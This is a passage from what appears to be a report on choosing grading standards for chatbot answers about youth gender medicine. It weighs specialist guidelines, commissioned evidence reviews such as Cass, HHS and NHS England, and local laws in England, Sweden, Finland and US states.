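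The Endocrine Society replied that it stands by the rigour of its work, and that the Cass Review, which drew on the York appraisal, contains no new research contradicting the society's recommendations. This doesn't answer the criticism, which is about how the panel used existing research.

WPATH and the Endocrine Society were among only six issuers in the table to score above 30% for rigour on AGREE II, so by this measure their guidelines are better than most of the national guidance an auditor might use instead. The Endocrine Society also had the highest score for editorial independence, while Finland scored zero. AGREE II assesses how a panel worked and how fully it reported that work, and a panel with poor procedures can still give sound advice. An auditor should take a low score as a reason to check the answer key against other sources, not as proof that its answers are wrong.

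The York team searched only up to 2022 and appraised neither of the two commissioned reviews, so its scores do not support them either. NHS England paid for the appraisal to inform the Cass Review, although Taylor and colleagues state that the funder had no role in how they conducted the study.

### Guidelines that cite one another

Taylor and colleagues also traced how the guidelines influenced one another. WPATH cosponsored the Endocrine Society guideline, commented on its drafts and adopted some of its recommendations. An Australian team based its first draft on WPATH's 2012 edition, and a New Zealand team adopted many recommendations from both societies. WPATH then cited the Australian and New Zealand guidelines several times in SOC-8 to support its own advice. A reader who followed those citations could end up back at WPATH's 2012 edition without finding a new study.

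Position statements can themselves draw on existing guidelines. *A call for SASOP to review their position* objects that the South African Society of Psychiatrists' team relied on local and international guidelines and some recent publications instead of a process such as AGREE II.

Borrowing from specialists is sensible for a small society that can't afford its own reviews. Taylor and colleagues accept that panels often rely on expert consensus when evidence is limited, but say panels less commonly rely so heavily on other guidelines. A panel can also start from its own systematic review and still reach a similar position, as the NHMRC's committee did on puberty blockers in 2026. However, the Swedish board compared both societies' recommendations with its own review and chose a more restrictive policy. An auditor can learn more from these two reviews than from counting the guidelines that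 repeat WPATH's advice.

### Authors with a stake in the treatment

Critics also object that guideline authors' work depends on the treatments they assess. One example is Loren Schechter, a surgeon who took part in the 2023 ChatGPT audit. In its list of ethics committee members, WPATH (2024) describes him as chief of gender-affirmation surgery at Rush University, a member of WPATH's executive committee and a co-lead of the SOC-8 surgery chapter. Advice in that chapter against such surgery would affect his own practice.

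Surgeons help write surgical guidelines in every field, because few other people know the operations well enough. WPATH did not pay its committee members. Coleman and colleagues report that most of the project's expenses went to Johns Hopkins and that a Tawani Foundation grant covered part of the cost. The Delphi vote also limited any one author's influence.

The vote is a weaker safeguard if most voters share the same stake, and belief in a treatment can influence a panel as much as money can. Having people from outside the field grade the recommendations would have been a stronger safeguard, but WPATH left the grading to the chapter members who had drafted them.

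The Endocrine Society notes, as evidence of restraint, that about 85% of adolescents diagnosed with gender dysphoria receive no puberty blockers or hormones. The figure comes from an analysis for Reuters and doesn't show how many of them wanted treatment but could not get it, so it is weak evidence of how cautious clinicians are.

The authors' stake matters more for some items than for others. An endocrinologist has little reason to misstate how often to check a patient's hormone levels but may overestimate how much the treatment helps, because patients who are unhappy with it may not come back.

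### What the court documents show

Alabama obtained WPATH's internal emails while defending its ban on medical transition for minors, and a federal court unsealed many of them in 2024. One exhibit shows that work on SOC-8 began in an ordinary way. In June 2018, Robinson, who directed the Johns Hopkins centre that reviewed evidence for SOC-8, sent the adolescent chapter a draft method and timeline, and told its leads that an early task was to identify the specific statements to consider (Robinson, 2018).

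Later emails are more damaging. In 2020 Robinson told a federal research agency that her team had found little to no evidence about children and adolescents, and that WPATH was trying to restrict the team's ability to publish. WPATH had adopted a policy requiring the team to get approval before publishing. The team did publish a review of hormone treatment and mental health in 2021, so WPATH did not suppress all of the team's work.

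In the adolescent chapter of SOC-8, WPATH wrote that a systematic review of treatment outcomes was not possible because too few studies existed. That explanation is hard to accept, because the Swedish, Finnish and York teams all systematically reviewed this small literature, and finding little evidence is a valid result of such a review.

The emails also describe pressure from the office of Rachel Levine, then a senior HHS official, to remove the minimum ages that WPATH dropped in September 2022. Her staff feared that stated ages would help supporters of restrictive laws. The American Academy of Pediatrics warned that it would oppose SOC-8 if the ages stayed in. WPATH still defends the removal on clinical grounds. HealthDay's *American Medical Association Says Gender Surgeries for Minors Should Wait* (2026) quotes WPATH as saying that no definitive age suits every patient.

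WPATH may be right about that, whatever prompted the change, and Alabama, its opponent in court, chose which emails to highlight. But the emails suggest that politics influenced the change more than new research did. If a chatbot correctly said that WPATH sets no minimum age for hormones, but added that WPATH dropped the ages because studies had shown younger treatment to be safe, an auditor should mark that explanation wrong.

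### Criticism from trans scholars

Some critics think WPATH gives clinicians too much control. In *Prioritizing Trans Autonomy over Medical Authority in Gender-Affirming Care*, Jacobsen (2024) calls SOC-8 the most rigorous edition so far and welcomes its support for informed consent, in which clinicians explain the treatment and the patient decides. But Jacobsen finds that WPATH returns to clinician assessment whenever it sees more risk or uncertainty.

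In the adolescent chapter, WPATH expects a young person's gender incongruence to have lasted and suggests that clinicians consider whether the patient has thought about what to do if their priorities change. Jacobsen calls this a double bind, because a patient who expresses complete certainty could seem both ready and unready. Jacobsen would offer support alongside treatment instead of requiring more assessment first.

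The chapter on non-binary people gives a clearer example. WPATH recommends that surgeons consult a multidisciplinary team when a patient asks for an "individually customized" operation, partly because such operations have been studied less. Jacobsen points out that some of them are safer than the standard version. Creating a vulva without a vaginal canal, for instance, carries fewer risks than a full vaginoplasty.

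WPATH's supporters can reply that it has already removed many barriers. According to the medical website Science-Based Medicine, experts in trans health criticised the fifth edition of its Standards of Care for making psychotherapy compulsory. Supporters can also cite the lack of long-term research on treating adolescents without assessment. Jacobsen's argument is stronger for adults who understand the risks of a particular operation. An auditor who used SOC-8 alone might mark down a chatbot for telling such a patient that extra assessment is unnecessary, even though the patient and WPATH would disagree about who should decide, not about a medical fact.

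### Professional consensus in 2025–2026

The Endocrine Society wrote in a February 2026 letter that more than 20 medical societies support its guideline, including the American Medical Association (AMA) and the American Psychiatric Association. It cited a brief that medical organisations had filed with the US Supreme Court in 2024. By the time the society sent the letter, the AMA had changed its position on surgery.

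In August 2024, the American Society of Plastic Surgeons described "considerable uncertainty" about surgery for adolescents, and in February 2026 it advised waiting until at least 19. Barkley (2026), in *Major medical group comes out against gender transition for minors*, reports that the society cited the HHS review and saw low certainty that the benefits outweigh the risks. The same week as the society's advice, the AMA agreed that surgery should generally wait until adulthood.

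Both changes are narrower than some headlines suggested. According to The Advocate's *Two medical associations update their recommendations on gender-affirming care for trans youth*, the plastic surgeons said they were not issuing a new clinical practice guideline, and the AMA still supports other care for transgender minors. The American Academy of Pediatrics said its position had not changed. The AMA's new advice conflicts with the Endocrine Society guideline mainly on chest surgery, because the guideline already suggests waiting until 18 to remove the gonads or uterus.

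Critics agree that most US societies have not changed their positions. In October 2026, the Manhattan Institute complained in *HHS Issues New Demands to Major Medical Associations and More* that only the plastic surgeons and the American College of Pediatricians had broken with an "artificial consensus". The college, a small conservative group separate from the American Academy of Pediatrics, had already opposed these treatments for years. According to Angelus News' *New England Journal of Medicine publishes article against gender interventions for minors*, the psychiatrist Kathleen McDeavitt, who took part in the HHS review, also named the plastic surgeons as the exception among US societies.

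How much this consensus counts as evidence depends on how many societies examined the research themselves. Suppose a panel that does so is three times as likely to endorse good advice as bad advice. Two independent endorsements would then multiply the odds that the advice is good by nine, and 20 would multiply them by more than three billion. If 18 of the 20 societies trusted the other two instead of examining the research, all 20 endorsements together would multiply the odds only by nine.

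A spokesperson for the American Medical Association said it rarely issues specific clinical rules and often defers to specialty groups, HealthDay reported. So neither its earlier support for medical transition nor its agreement with the plastic surgeons against surgery adds much independent evidence.

Government pressure will make future changes to society guidelines harder to interpret. On 14 October 2026, HHS (2026) asked WPATH, the Endocrine Society, the AMA and others to state, within 10 business days, their positions on treating minors and any revisions they planned. Truthout's *HHS Demands Answers From Medical Orgs Over Support for Youth Gender-Affirming Care* lists the head of the American Academy of Pediatrics among the recipients. If a society changes its advice after such a letter, an auditor should check whether it also reviewed the evidence. A society might also keep its position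 to avoid appearing to give in.

An auditor can still use the two guidelines to represent mainstream US professional opinion on puberty blockers and hormones. They do not represent a consensus of medicine as a whole, because the Nordic authorities and the German Medical Assembly disagree with them. On surgery for minors, they no longer represent a consensus even within the United States.

### Questions that suit this standard

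Society guidelines work best for questions about adult care, especially practical ones. If a 35-year-old asks what monitoring to expect after starting testosterone, an auditor can grade the reply against the Endocrine Society's advice, and none of the commissioned reviews contains a competing answer.

For adolescents, the guidelines work well as a minimum standard. A reply that encourages a 15-year-old to start hormones without mentioning assessment or fertility fails even under the two standards most supportive of treatment, so the auditor can mark it wrong without settling the wider dispute.

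Specialist society guidelines are a poor standard for questions about how certain the evidence is, since SOC-8 doesn't rate it and the Endocrine Society's panel could not consider any study published after 2017. They are also a poor standard for questions about whether an eligible 13-year-old should start puberty blockers, unless the auditor labels the result as agreement with these societies. They can't settle whether the societies are trustworthy, since an auditor who used SOC-8 to grade an answer about SOC-8's reliability would be assuming that SOC-8 is reliable.

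Questions about what professional groups support need a different source. If a parent asks whether major US medical groups back mastectomy for 16-year-olds, the auditor has to check each group's current statement. An auditor using an answer key written in 2025 could mark a chatbot wrong for correctly reporting that the AMA now advises waiting.

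## The case for commissioned evidence reviews

Supporters of commissioned reviews want auditors to rely on people outside the field, who have less at stake in the treatment than the doctors who write its guidelines. NHS England chose Cass partly because she had never worked in gender services. The University of York researchers who appraised the studies for her specialise in reviewing health research, not in treating transgender patients.

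Outside reviewers can also choose their method before they know the results. For NHS England's *Masculinising medicines comprising testosterone monotherapy for children and young people* (2026), reviewers found 1,233 references, read 102 papers in full and included 11. They listed the papers they rejected, with reasons, so a reader who thinks they left out an important study can look up why.

That review is one of ten on hormones for under-18s that NHS England published in March 2026. Six of the ten, including *Testosterone monotherapy for children and young people with gender incongruence*, found no eligible studies. That result is useful to a parent who wants to know what researchers have shown, although a guideline panel, which has to recommend something, might pass over it.

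How far this argument supports a particular review depends on who wrote the review and how. The Cass and HHS reviews had very different origins, though commentators often cite them together.

### From the NHS commission to Cass's recommendations

NHS England commissioned Cass in autumn 2020, according to RCPCH, the professional body for British children's doctors. NHS England's *Terms of Reference for Review of Gender Identity Development Service* (2020) cites a significant increase in referrals to England's specialist clinic for under-18s and the clinic's move from psychotherapy to a model that also included hormone drugs. Cass therefore had to advise on a whole service, including assessment, diagnosis and the use of these drugs, and had about three and a half years to do it.

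The York team carried out seven systematic reviews for Cass, on topics including social transition, psychological support, puberty blockers and hormones. The journal *Archives of Disease in Childhood* published them alongside her final report in April 2024. Cass also commissioned interviews and planned to trace about 9,000 former patients into adulthood, but most of the NHS adult gender clinics refused to take part. That study could have provided more information on long-term outcomes than most of the papers York reviewed.

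The York team reviewed 53 studies of hormones and rated one as high quality, 33 as moderate and 19 as low. It left the low-quality studies out of its synthesis of the results. The team concluded that hormones may improve psychological health in the short term, but it could draw no conclusion about gender dysphoria, body satisfaction or fertility.

York did not recommend for or against treatment. Cass made the treatment recommendations herself, drawing on the interviews, clinic data and her own judgement as well as the reviews. Some of her advice follows York's findings fairly closely. For example, York found somewhat better evidence of psychological benefit for hormones than for blockers, and Cass was more willing to allow hormones.

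Some of Cass's advice goes beyond York's findings. They don't show that hormones become safer or more useful at 16, which was roughly the age the NHS already used. Cass also wanted a national team of specialists to discuss every patient under 18 before hormone treatment began, which may be a sensible safeguard but is not a research finding. An auditor who names "Cass" as the standard should specify whether the answer key comes from York's findings or Cass's recommendations, because a reader could accept the findings and reject the recommendations.

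### The claim that Cass discarded 98% of studies

Soon after Cass published her final report, critics falsely claimed on social media that she had thrown out 98% of the research. The claim probably comes from a misreading of York's reviews of puberty blockers and hormones, which together covered 103 studies.

| York's rating | Blockers | Hormones | Total | In the synthesis? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
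| High quality | 1 | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| Moderate quality | 25 | 33 | 58 | Yes |
| Low quality | 24 | 19 | 43 | No |

Only two of the 103 studies earned the top rating, so 98% fell short of it. But the York team also used the moderate-quality studies, for a total of 60 (58%), and set aside the other 43 (42%). It graded studies with a version of the Newcastle-Ottawa Scale, a checklist for observational research, and did not reject any for not being randomised trials.

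An auditor can mark the 98% claim wrong under any of the competing standards, since it is about what York did. A chatbot could still correctly report that critics object to leaving out the 43 low-quality studies.

### Critics of Cass and the replies

In July 2024, McNamara and colleagues, several of whom treat transgender adolescents, published a critique through a project at Yale Law School. They objected that York had not used GRADE and that Cass had called evidence "weak" without a defined scale. They also argued that she had no standard procedure for turning York's findings into recommendations.

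Cheung, Abbruzzese and colleagues replied in *Archives of Disease in Childhood* that the Yale paper misrepresented the review, and they criticised its use in court cases. A later review supports Cass on GRADE. In 2026, NHS England's reviewers used a modified version of GRADE and rated the certainty of every outcome they could assess as very low. They assessed a different set of studies, but their ratings give no reason to think that GRADE would have made York's conclusions more favourable to treatment.

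The objection about procedure is stronger. A guideline panel using GRADE must explain how it weighed benefits, harms and values for each recommendation, and Cass did not. Her defenders can answer that she was advising on a health service, not writing a guideline. That is a fair defence, but it also counts against using her recommendations to grade advice to an individual patient.

In 2025, Noone and colleagues published the most detailed methodological criticism in *BMC Medical Research Methodology*. They assessed York's seven reviews with ROBIS, a tool for finding bias in systematic reviews, and judged all seven to be at high risk of bias. This was partly because York had departed from its preregistered plan without explanation, for example by grading studies with a different checklist from the one it had specified. They also accused Cass of a double standard, because some of the research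 she commissioned had the kinds of weaknesses York had criticised in other studies.

McDeavitt, Cohn and Kulatunga-Moruzi answered this and other critiques in the *Journal of Sex & Marital Therapy*, arguing that the critics made factual errors and misunderstood how reviewers work. The departures from York's plan matter, because a fixed method is one of the main reasons to trust a systematic review. But a high risk of bias doesn't show that a conclusion is wrong. To overturn York's conclusion, critics would need to show that a different checklist or the omitted studies would have changed the findings. Reviewers in Sweden and Finland also found the evidence limited, without relying on York.

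Moore and colleagues argued in the *Medical Journal of Australia* in 2025 that Cass's recommendations contradict her findings. Cass accepted that some young people benefit from puberty blockers, they wrote, but her advice left none able to get them. They said she recommended more psychological treatment despite finding little evidence that it relieves gender dysphoria. They also said she treated the evidence of benefit from medical transition as weak while stressing possible harms that had even weaker support.

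Cass can answer the objection about psychological treatment, because she recommended it for distress and for conditions such as depression, for which researchers have tested it widely in other young people. The objection about blockers is harder to answer. Cass wanted patients to have access through research, but in January 2026 NHS England and its research partner were still setting up the study. Until a study opens, a patient who qualifies for blockers under Cass's advice has no way to get them. A regulator might reasonably ask for less proof of harm than of benefit before restricting a drug. But that is a rule for making decisions under uncertainty, and an auditor shouldn't let a chatbot present a suspected harm as an established one.

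Few people on either side of this exchange are outsiders. Ken Pang, who co-wrote both the Yale and Australian papers, is a paediatrician in Melbourne's youth gender service. Evgenia Abbruzzese and Kathleen McDeavitt, who each co-wrote a rebuttal, also co-wrote the HHS review.

### From a presidential order to the HHS review

President Trump ordered the HHS review in January 2025. Dawson reports that the order was titled "Protecting Children From Chemical and Surgical Mutilation", so the president had stated his view of the treatments before the review began. Cass's commissioners had concerns about the clinic but did not announce a conclusion in advance.

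The HHS review could meet a 90-day deadline because it is an umbrella review, which collects and appraises existing systematic reviews. An umbrella review inherits any gaps in the reviews it covers. The HHS review covers the University of York systematic reviews that the Cass Review relied on, so its finding that the evidence is weak is only partly independent of the Cass Review's.

In HHS's *Supplement to Treatment for Pediatric Gender Dysphoria* (2025), the ethicist Johan Bester, one of the peer reviewers, explains that studies of young people had monitored harms poorly, so the review's authors turned to what doctors know about the drugs from other uses and from basic science. Bester considers this sound practice, and for some harms it clearly is. Nobody needs a new trial to show that removing the ovaries causes infertility. But the authors did not accept the same kind of indirect reasoning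 as proof of benefit. An auditor using the HHS review should therefore separate harms measured in these patients from harms the authors inferred.

HHS's conclusion that clinicians should refuse to provide the treatments comes from the ethical part of its review. The authors argue that a doctor has no duty to offer a treatment whose benefits are uncertain and whose risks are serious. An umbrella review can show that the benefits are uncertain, but it can't determine how much risk is acceptable. An auditor who failed a chatbot for telling a 16-year-old that hormones might be an option would be using the HHS review as a clinical practice guideline, which HHS says it is not.

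### The authors, the peer reviews and the replies

HHS withheld its authors' names in May 2025 and released them in November. The supplement lists nine people: four doctors, two philosophers, a political scientist, a health-care researcher and a specialist in research methods. Five of them disclosed payments for legal consulting, expert testimony or speaking on this subject. Some authors' affiliations may also pose a conflict. Leor Sapir works for the Manhattan Institute, which campaigns against medical transition for minors, and Abbruzzese is affiliated with the Society for Evidence-Based Gender Medicine (SEGM), a group sceptical of it.

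These disclosures weaken the claim that commissioned reviewers have less at stake. An endocrinologist who provides hormones has an interest in finding that they work, but a consultant paid to advise lawyers on the subject has an interest too. The claim is more convincing for York, whose researchers had no comparable role in the dispute.

SEGM's *US Department of Health and Human Services releases final report* (2025) reports that the supplement contains nine external peer reviews. HHS requested seven of them, and two groups of critics sent the other two unasked. The American Academy of Pediatrics and the Endocrine Society declined invitations to take part. The reviewers saw the text only after HHS had published it, so they could prompt corrections but not delay publication. HHS was more open than many journals in one respect, because it published the seven reviews it had requested and replies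 to all nine.

The American Psychiatric Association accepted its invitation and was highly critical. It made these main objections:

- HHS had named only one author, so readers could not judge the others' expertise or conflicts of interest.
- HHS had not explained clearly how it chose studies and assessed their quality.
- HHS had left out conclusions of Cass's that didn't fit its own, including her view that transition will be the best outcome for some young people.
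- HHS gave no sign of having consulted transgender people, their families or the clinicians who treat them.
- HHS had examined the possible harms of treatment but not those of withholding it.

HHS answered the objection about anonymity by publishing the authors' names and disclosures. The association's objection was correct when it was written, and Bester, who otherwise praised the review, had made the same complaint. The objection about how studies were chosen is weaker, because Bester found search terms, inclusion criteria and a diagram of included and excluded studies in two chapters of the May text.

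The authors also have a reasonable answer on withholding treatment. If the evidence is too weak to show that hormones relieve depression, it is also too weak to show that going without them causes depression. But by the same reasoning, nobody has shown that withholding them is harmless. An auditor should mark a chatbot down for confidently claiming either that withholding hormones causes depression or that it is harmless.

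Naming the authors does not answer the objection that HHS consulted no patients or families. Such consultation matters more for judging which risks are worth taking than for summarizing studies.

Supporters of the review have overstated what the peer reviewers said. City Journal, which the Manhattan Institute publishes, reported that they praised the methodology and did not challenge the finding of low certainty. But the psychiatric association said the review fell short of the rigour needed to guide policy, though it did not directly dispute the low-certainty rating. It listed further studies for HHS to consider, including York's own review of puberty blockers.

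Bester also advised against strongly endorsing psychotherapy for gender dysphoria. He warned that a therapy that helps other distressed young people might not help these patients and called for studies to test this.

HHS (2025) announced the final version of its review as a report "discrediting" what it called "sex-rejecting procedures". A finding of low-certainty evidence does not discredit a treatment, since the treatment may still work. An auditor should base the grading key on the review, not the press release.

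### Why York found 53 studies and NHS England found 11

Reviewers who follow a fixed method can still get different results if they start with different rules. Critics say NHS England's ten reviews included 11 or 17 studies, compared with York's 53. NHS England's documents show that both 11 and 17 are correct, because some studies appear in more than one review and the higher figure counts them each time.

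The review of testosterone alone included 11 studies. NHS England's *Feminising medicines comprising oestrogen monotherapy for children and young people* (2026) included four of those 11. Two more reviews, one of them NHS England's *Masculinising medicines comprising testosterone with gonadotrophin-releasing hormone (GnRH) analogues* (2026), covered hormones combined with GnRH drugs for patients who wanted a binary transition (to male or female). Each included one of the 11. The remaining six reviews, on treatment for non-binary patients, included no studies. The reviews' counts add up to 17, but they cover only 11 different studies.

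| | York, for Cass | NHS England, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| End of search | 2022 | June and July 2025 |
| Questions | One review of hormones | Ten, divided by drug and by binary or non-binary identity |
| Patients who had already taken puberty blockers | Included | Out of scope |
| Rating | Quality of each study | Certainty for each outcome |
| Different studies included | 53, of which 34 were in the synthesis | 11 |
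| Finding on mental health | Hormones may help in the short term | Very low certainty |

The two lists barely overlap. Six of NHS England's 11 studies appeared in 2023 or 2024, after York's search ended, so at most five could have been among York's 53. NHS England's reviewers therefore left out at least 48 studies that York had accepted.

The rule on puberty blockers probably accounts for much of the difference. The British trans advocacy group TransActual counts at least 38 studies that the reviewers excluded under this rule alone (*Letter to James Palmer regarding Evidence Reviews of GAHT for Under 18s*). It points out that blockers followed by hormones was the standard treatment for years, including in Britain.

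The rule has a reasonable purpose. If patients took blockers and then testosterone, researchers may be unable to tell which drug caused a change. The results may also apply poorly to future NHS patients, who can no longer get blockers routinely. But the reviewers could have included these studies and lowered the certainty rating because the patients differed, as they did with other mismatches. For example, three of the four oestrogen studies included adults as well as adolescents, and the reviewers kept them and noted the problem. TransActual also argues that the excluded studies could at least have provided information about risks.

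The number of separate questions also affected which studies could be included. A study that combined results for patients on testosterone and patients on oestrogen would have been hard to use in any of the ten reviews, but York could include it in its single review.

Another critic's headline figure is less useful. Erin In The Morning's *New NHS England Review Excluded 97% Of All Trans Studies* calculates its percentage from 547 papers read in full and 17 inclusions. Both totals are right, but the 547 combines ten separate screenings, so a paper that reviewers checked for several questions counts several times. Reviewers also found that many of the papers they read in full didn't address the question, so the figure doesn't show that NHS England rejected 97% of the relevant research.

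York used "moderate quality" to rate how well researchers had carried out each study, while NHS England used "very low certainty" to rate the evidence from all the studies of an outcome together. Several competently run studies without comparison groups could be of moderate quality and still provide evidence of very low certainty, so a chatbot could report both ratings without contradicting itself.

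Other commissioned reviewers have reached more favourable conclusions. Utah's legislature asked for a review when it restricted these treatments, and pharmacy researchers at the University of Utah concluded that the evidence supported the treatments' benefits for young people's mental health. The Australian committee found that the evidence was of low certainty but still conditionally recommended puberty blockers for some patients. An auditor who wanted to use a government-commissioned review as the standard would still have to decide which government's review to use.

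### What an auditor can grade with these reviews

Commissioned reviews are most useful for questions about what researchers have found. Suppose a parent asks whether oestrogen makes transgender teenagers depressed. NHS England describes a study in which patients taking oestrogen had a higher average depression score (18.1) than those not taking it (15.5), while patients taking testosterone had a lower score (13.4) than those not taking it (18.3). The researchers measured each group only once, so they couldn't tell whether the drugs had changed anyone's mood or the groups had differed from the start. An auditor should fail a chatbot that uses these figures to claim that oestrogen causes depression or that testosterone relieves it.

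The testosterone reviewers found no eligible study of regret, but they did find a study in which three of 119 patients stopped treatment. Two of the three were satisfied with the changes they already had, and one had reassessed their gender identity. A chatbot would be wrong to report that nobody regrets treatment or to count all three as regretting it. The review supports saying that no study met its criteria, but not that no research exists, because the reviewers excluded patients who had taken blockers.

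For questions like these, the answer key should give the review's name, search date and main exclusions. Where York and NHS England differ, as they do on mental health, an auditor could accept either finding if the chatbot states it with the right degree of confidence. An answer such as "Some studies suggest a short-term improvement, but the evidence is very uncertain" is compatible with both.

The reviews can't determine what a particular patient should do. For a 16-year-old considering testosterone, Cass would allow treatment with extreme caution, and HHS would have the doctor refuse. NHS England commissioned Cass's review, but two years later its *Feminising and masculinising medicines in the management of gender incongruence* (2026) took a more restrictive position than hers, concluding that there is too little evidence to offer hormones routinely to under-18s. All three considered the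 evidence weak but reached different recommendations, so an auditor can't derive a single correct recommendation from that finding.

Answers about adults need a different standard. PinkNews' *NHS England to conduct ‘evidence review’ into HRT for trans adults* (2026) reports that the halt to new prescriptions applied only to youth services and that adult clinics would continue to prescribe hormones. A chatbot would therefore be wrong to tell a 25-year-old that the halt applied to them.

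## The case for the rules in force where the user lives

Supporters of a local standard would grade a chatbot's reply against the law and health-service policy where the user lives. A parent in Leeds who asks whether a 15-year-old can start hormones needs to know whether the NHS will prescribe them, whatever the evidence reviews found. A chatbot relying on the Endocrine Society guideline might reply that a specialist team can start hormones once it has confirmed that the gender incongruence persists and the child can consent. That reply reports the guideline correctly, but England's NHS youth service isn't starting hormones for anyone, so the family could spend months seeking a referral for treatment the service won't provide. In Texas, the same reply could lead a family to ask a doctor for treatment that state law forbids. In Stockholm, it would lead a parent to expect routine access to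 a treatment that Swedish guidance reserves for research and exceptional cases.

Local rules are also easier to agree on. An auditor who supports the Texas ban and one who opposes it can both read the statute and would write the same answer key for whether the treatment is legal there.

### One question in five places

The table gives an answer key for "Can my 15-year-old start hormones?", using the rules as they stood in December 2026.

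| Place | Rule | Answer the key should accept |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | National guidance limits hormones for minors to research and exceptional cases | Usually not |
| Finland | Public hospitals may consider them after specialist assessment if the identity is lasting and the dysphoria severe | Possibly, at one of two university hospitals |
| England | The NHS has paused new prescriptions for under-18s | Not through the NHS |
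| Texas | State law bans medical transition for minors | No |
| California | The state has no ban | Legally yes, if a clinician agrees, but check who will pay |

Practice in Sweden may differ from the national guidance. In Gender Clinic News' *Not so cautious Sweden*, the psychiatrist Sven Román claims that clinics still provide "affirmative treatment" and that the authorities barely monitor compliance. Román strongly opposes the treatment. The charts he supplied count diagnoses, not prescriptions, so they can't show how many minors start hormones.

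### England's limits on hormones and blockers

Even before 2026, the NHS did not offer hormones to 15-year-olds. Pulse, a magazine for GPs, reports that earlier guidance ruled them out for under-16s. NHS England's *Clinical policy* (2026), a guide to its public consultation, explains that 16- and 17-year-olds could get them only if a national team of specialists endorsed the referral. A parent might therefore have planned to wait until the child turned 16. That option ended on 9 March 2026, when NHS England paused new prescriptions for under-18s. Its *Clinical Commissioning Policy Proposition* (2026) also proposes to stop offering the drugs routinely.

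Streeting (2026), then the health secretary, told Parliament that the pause would last at least until NHS England settled a final policy. The consultation closed on 7 June. TransActual (2026) still called the withdrawal a proposal when it wrote to Yvette Cooper, by then health secretary, on 5 October. NHS England appears not to have published a final policy by early December. An auditor should accept "paused, with a proposal to end it" and reject "permanently ended".

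The pause does not stop treatment for 16- and 17-year-olds who already receive hormones from the NHS, but the official documents differ on the terms for continuing. In the policy proposition, NHS England requires the patient, a parent or guardian and the lead clinician to agree in writing that continuing is in the patient's best interests. Streeting described a shared decision between clinician and patient that involves the family "as appropriate". An auditor who based the answer key on one document could mark down a chatbot for correctly reporting the other.

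Human Rights Watch's *NHS England Blocks Access to Gender-Affirming Hormone Therapies* (2026) notes that the pause also doesn't affect private doctors or the rest of the UK. Streeting said the government was examining private prescribing, and that NHS England would again advise GPs not to share care with unregulated providers. Some families go outside the NHS. Good Law Project uses donations to pay for such care, according to its *Thanks to you we are funding private healthcare for 24 trans children* (2026).

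Individual doctors may also depart from national policy. Barnes (2026), in *Brighton GP prescribed sex hormones to children as young as 12*, reported that an investigation into the practice had found "wholly inadequate" care. A chatbot that told a parent no GP in England had prescribed hormones to a child under 16 would be wrong, even though its claim would be consistent with the policy.

Puberty blockers face tighter limits because legislation also restricts private prescribing (NHS England, 2026). Bennett's *Gender-affirming hormone treatment for children halted by NHS* describes the drugs as banned for under-18s since 2024. A chatbot that repeated this without saying that the ban applies to treatment for gender dysphoria could alarm the parent of a seven-year-old who takes the drugs for precocious puberty.

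The planned exception is a clinical trial called Pathways. Its organisers launched it in November 2025, but by February 2026 it was on hold because of concerns about long-term biological harm, before anyone had joined. *NHS puberty blocker study sets minimum ages for trans young people* (Sugg, 2026) reports that by June they had set a new start date of 1 August and added minimum ages. The Christian Institute's *High Court refuses to stop puberty blocker trial despite child safety concerns* reports that opponents failed to win an emergency injunction. A planned start date doesn't show that a trial is accepting patients, so an auditor should check its status on the day of the test.

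### Legal but hard to get in the United States

In Texas the answer is no. Gender Clinic News' *An illusion that demands sacrifice* reported in November 2026 that a Democratic legislator had filed a bill to repeal the ban, and cited a journalist who expects the Republican Senate to block it. An answer key for Texas should treat travel to another state as a separate question, because a rule about what Texas doctors may do doesn't cover what a family can get elsewhere.

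In California, a doctor can legally prescribe hormones to a 15-year-old, but the family also has to find a clinic and a way to pay. The federal government has issued a final rule ending its payments for these treatments under Medicaid and the Children's Health Insurance Program, which cover people on low incomes and many children. States may still use their own money. In October 2026 the Manhattan Institute reported that California and Massachusetts had promised to keep paying while lawsuits continued, and that Arizona and Virginia were ending coverage. A chatbot could correctly tell a Virginia family that hormones are legal but not mention the coverage change, and the family could face a bill they can't afford.

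Oregon shows that private insurance needs checking as well. State law requires commercial insurers to cover medical transition, but the Manhattan Institute reports that officials have temporarily stopped checking whether insurers comply. They feared that the detailed records needed for those checks could be used against patients and doctors. An answer key for a US state should therefore have separate items for what the law permits, what the family's insurer pays for and whether a local clinic is taking patients.

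### Outdated rules and unknown locations

New Zealand's rules on puberty blockers changed faster than most developers could retrain a model. In November 2025 the government moved to ban new prescriptions for gender dysphoria. A professional association challenged the regulations the next month, and a court blocked their enforcement while the case continued. In October 2026 the High Court ruled them unlawful and set them aside, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Puberty blocker restrictions for gender-diverse youth overturned by High Court*. A model trained on news from November 2025 could still be telling parents that new prescriptions are banned.

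Web search helps, but old reports of the ban stay online and a chatbot may find those first. It may also misread a new rule. Gender Clinic News reported that Colorado voters passed a measure on "transition surgeries" by 52% to 48% in November 2026. A chatbot that read only the headline might tell a Colorado parent that the state had banned hormones. An auditor's answer key written in October could also be wrong by December. The auditor can fix this by dating every item and rechecking it against the official text when the chatbots answer.

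A chatbot also can't apply local rules without the user's location. "The UK" is too broad, because NHS England's pause covers Leeds but not Edinburgh. If the parent doesn't name a place, a flat "yes" or "no" could be wrong, since the correct answer is "no" in Texas and "yes" in California. The chatbot would do best to ask where the family lives or explain how the answer varies by location. Auditors can test this by asking the question once with a location and once without.

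Some users will have good reason not to give their location. If Oregon's officials worry about how others might use treatment records, a parent in Texas may worry about telling a technology company that their child wants hormones. An auditor shouldn't penalise a chatbot that accepts a user's refusal to give a location and instead explains how to look up the local rules.

### The January 2025 order on treatment of minors

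The most serious objection to a local standard is that a government could change the "correct" medical answer by changing its policy. US federal policy shows how much the answer could change this way.

*Executive Order 14187* (Trump, 2025) declared on 28 January 2025 that the United States would not "fund, sponsor, promote, assist, or support" the transition of a child. It defines a child as anyone under 19, so an 18-year-old who is an adult under California law is a child under the order. It calls puberty blockers, hormones and surgery used for transition "chemical and surgical mutilation".

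In a section titled "Ending Reliance on Junk Science", Trump blamed the treatments on guidance from WPATH, "which lacks scientific integrity". He ordered that "agencies shall rescind or amend all policies that rely on WPATH guidance", including SOC-8. He also commissioned the HHS review in that section. A later White House report on carrying out the order, archived by The American Presidency Project, also calls the basis for the treatments "junk-science".

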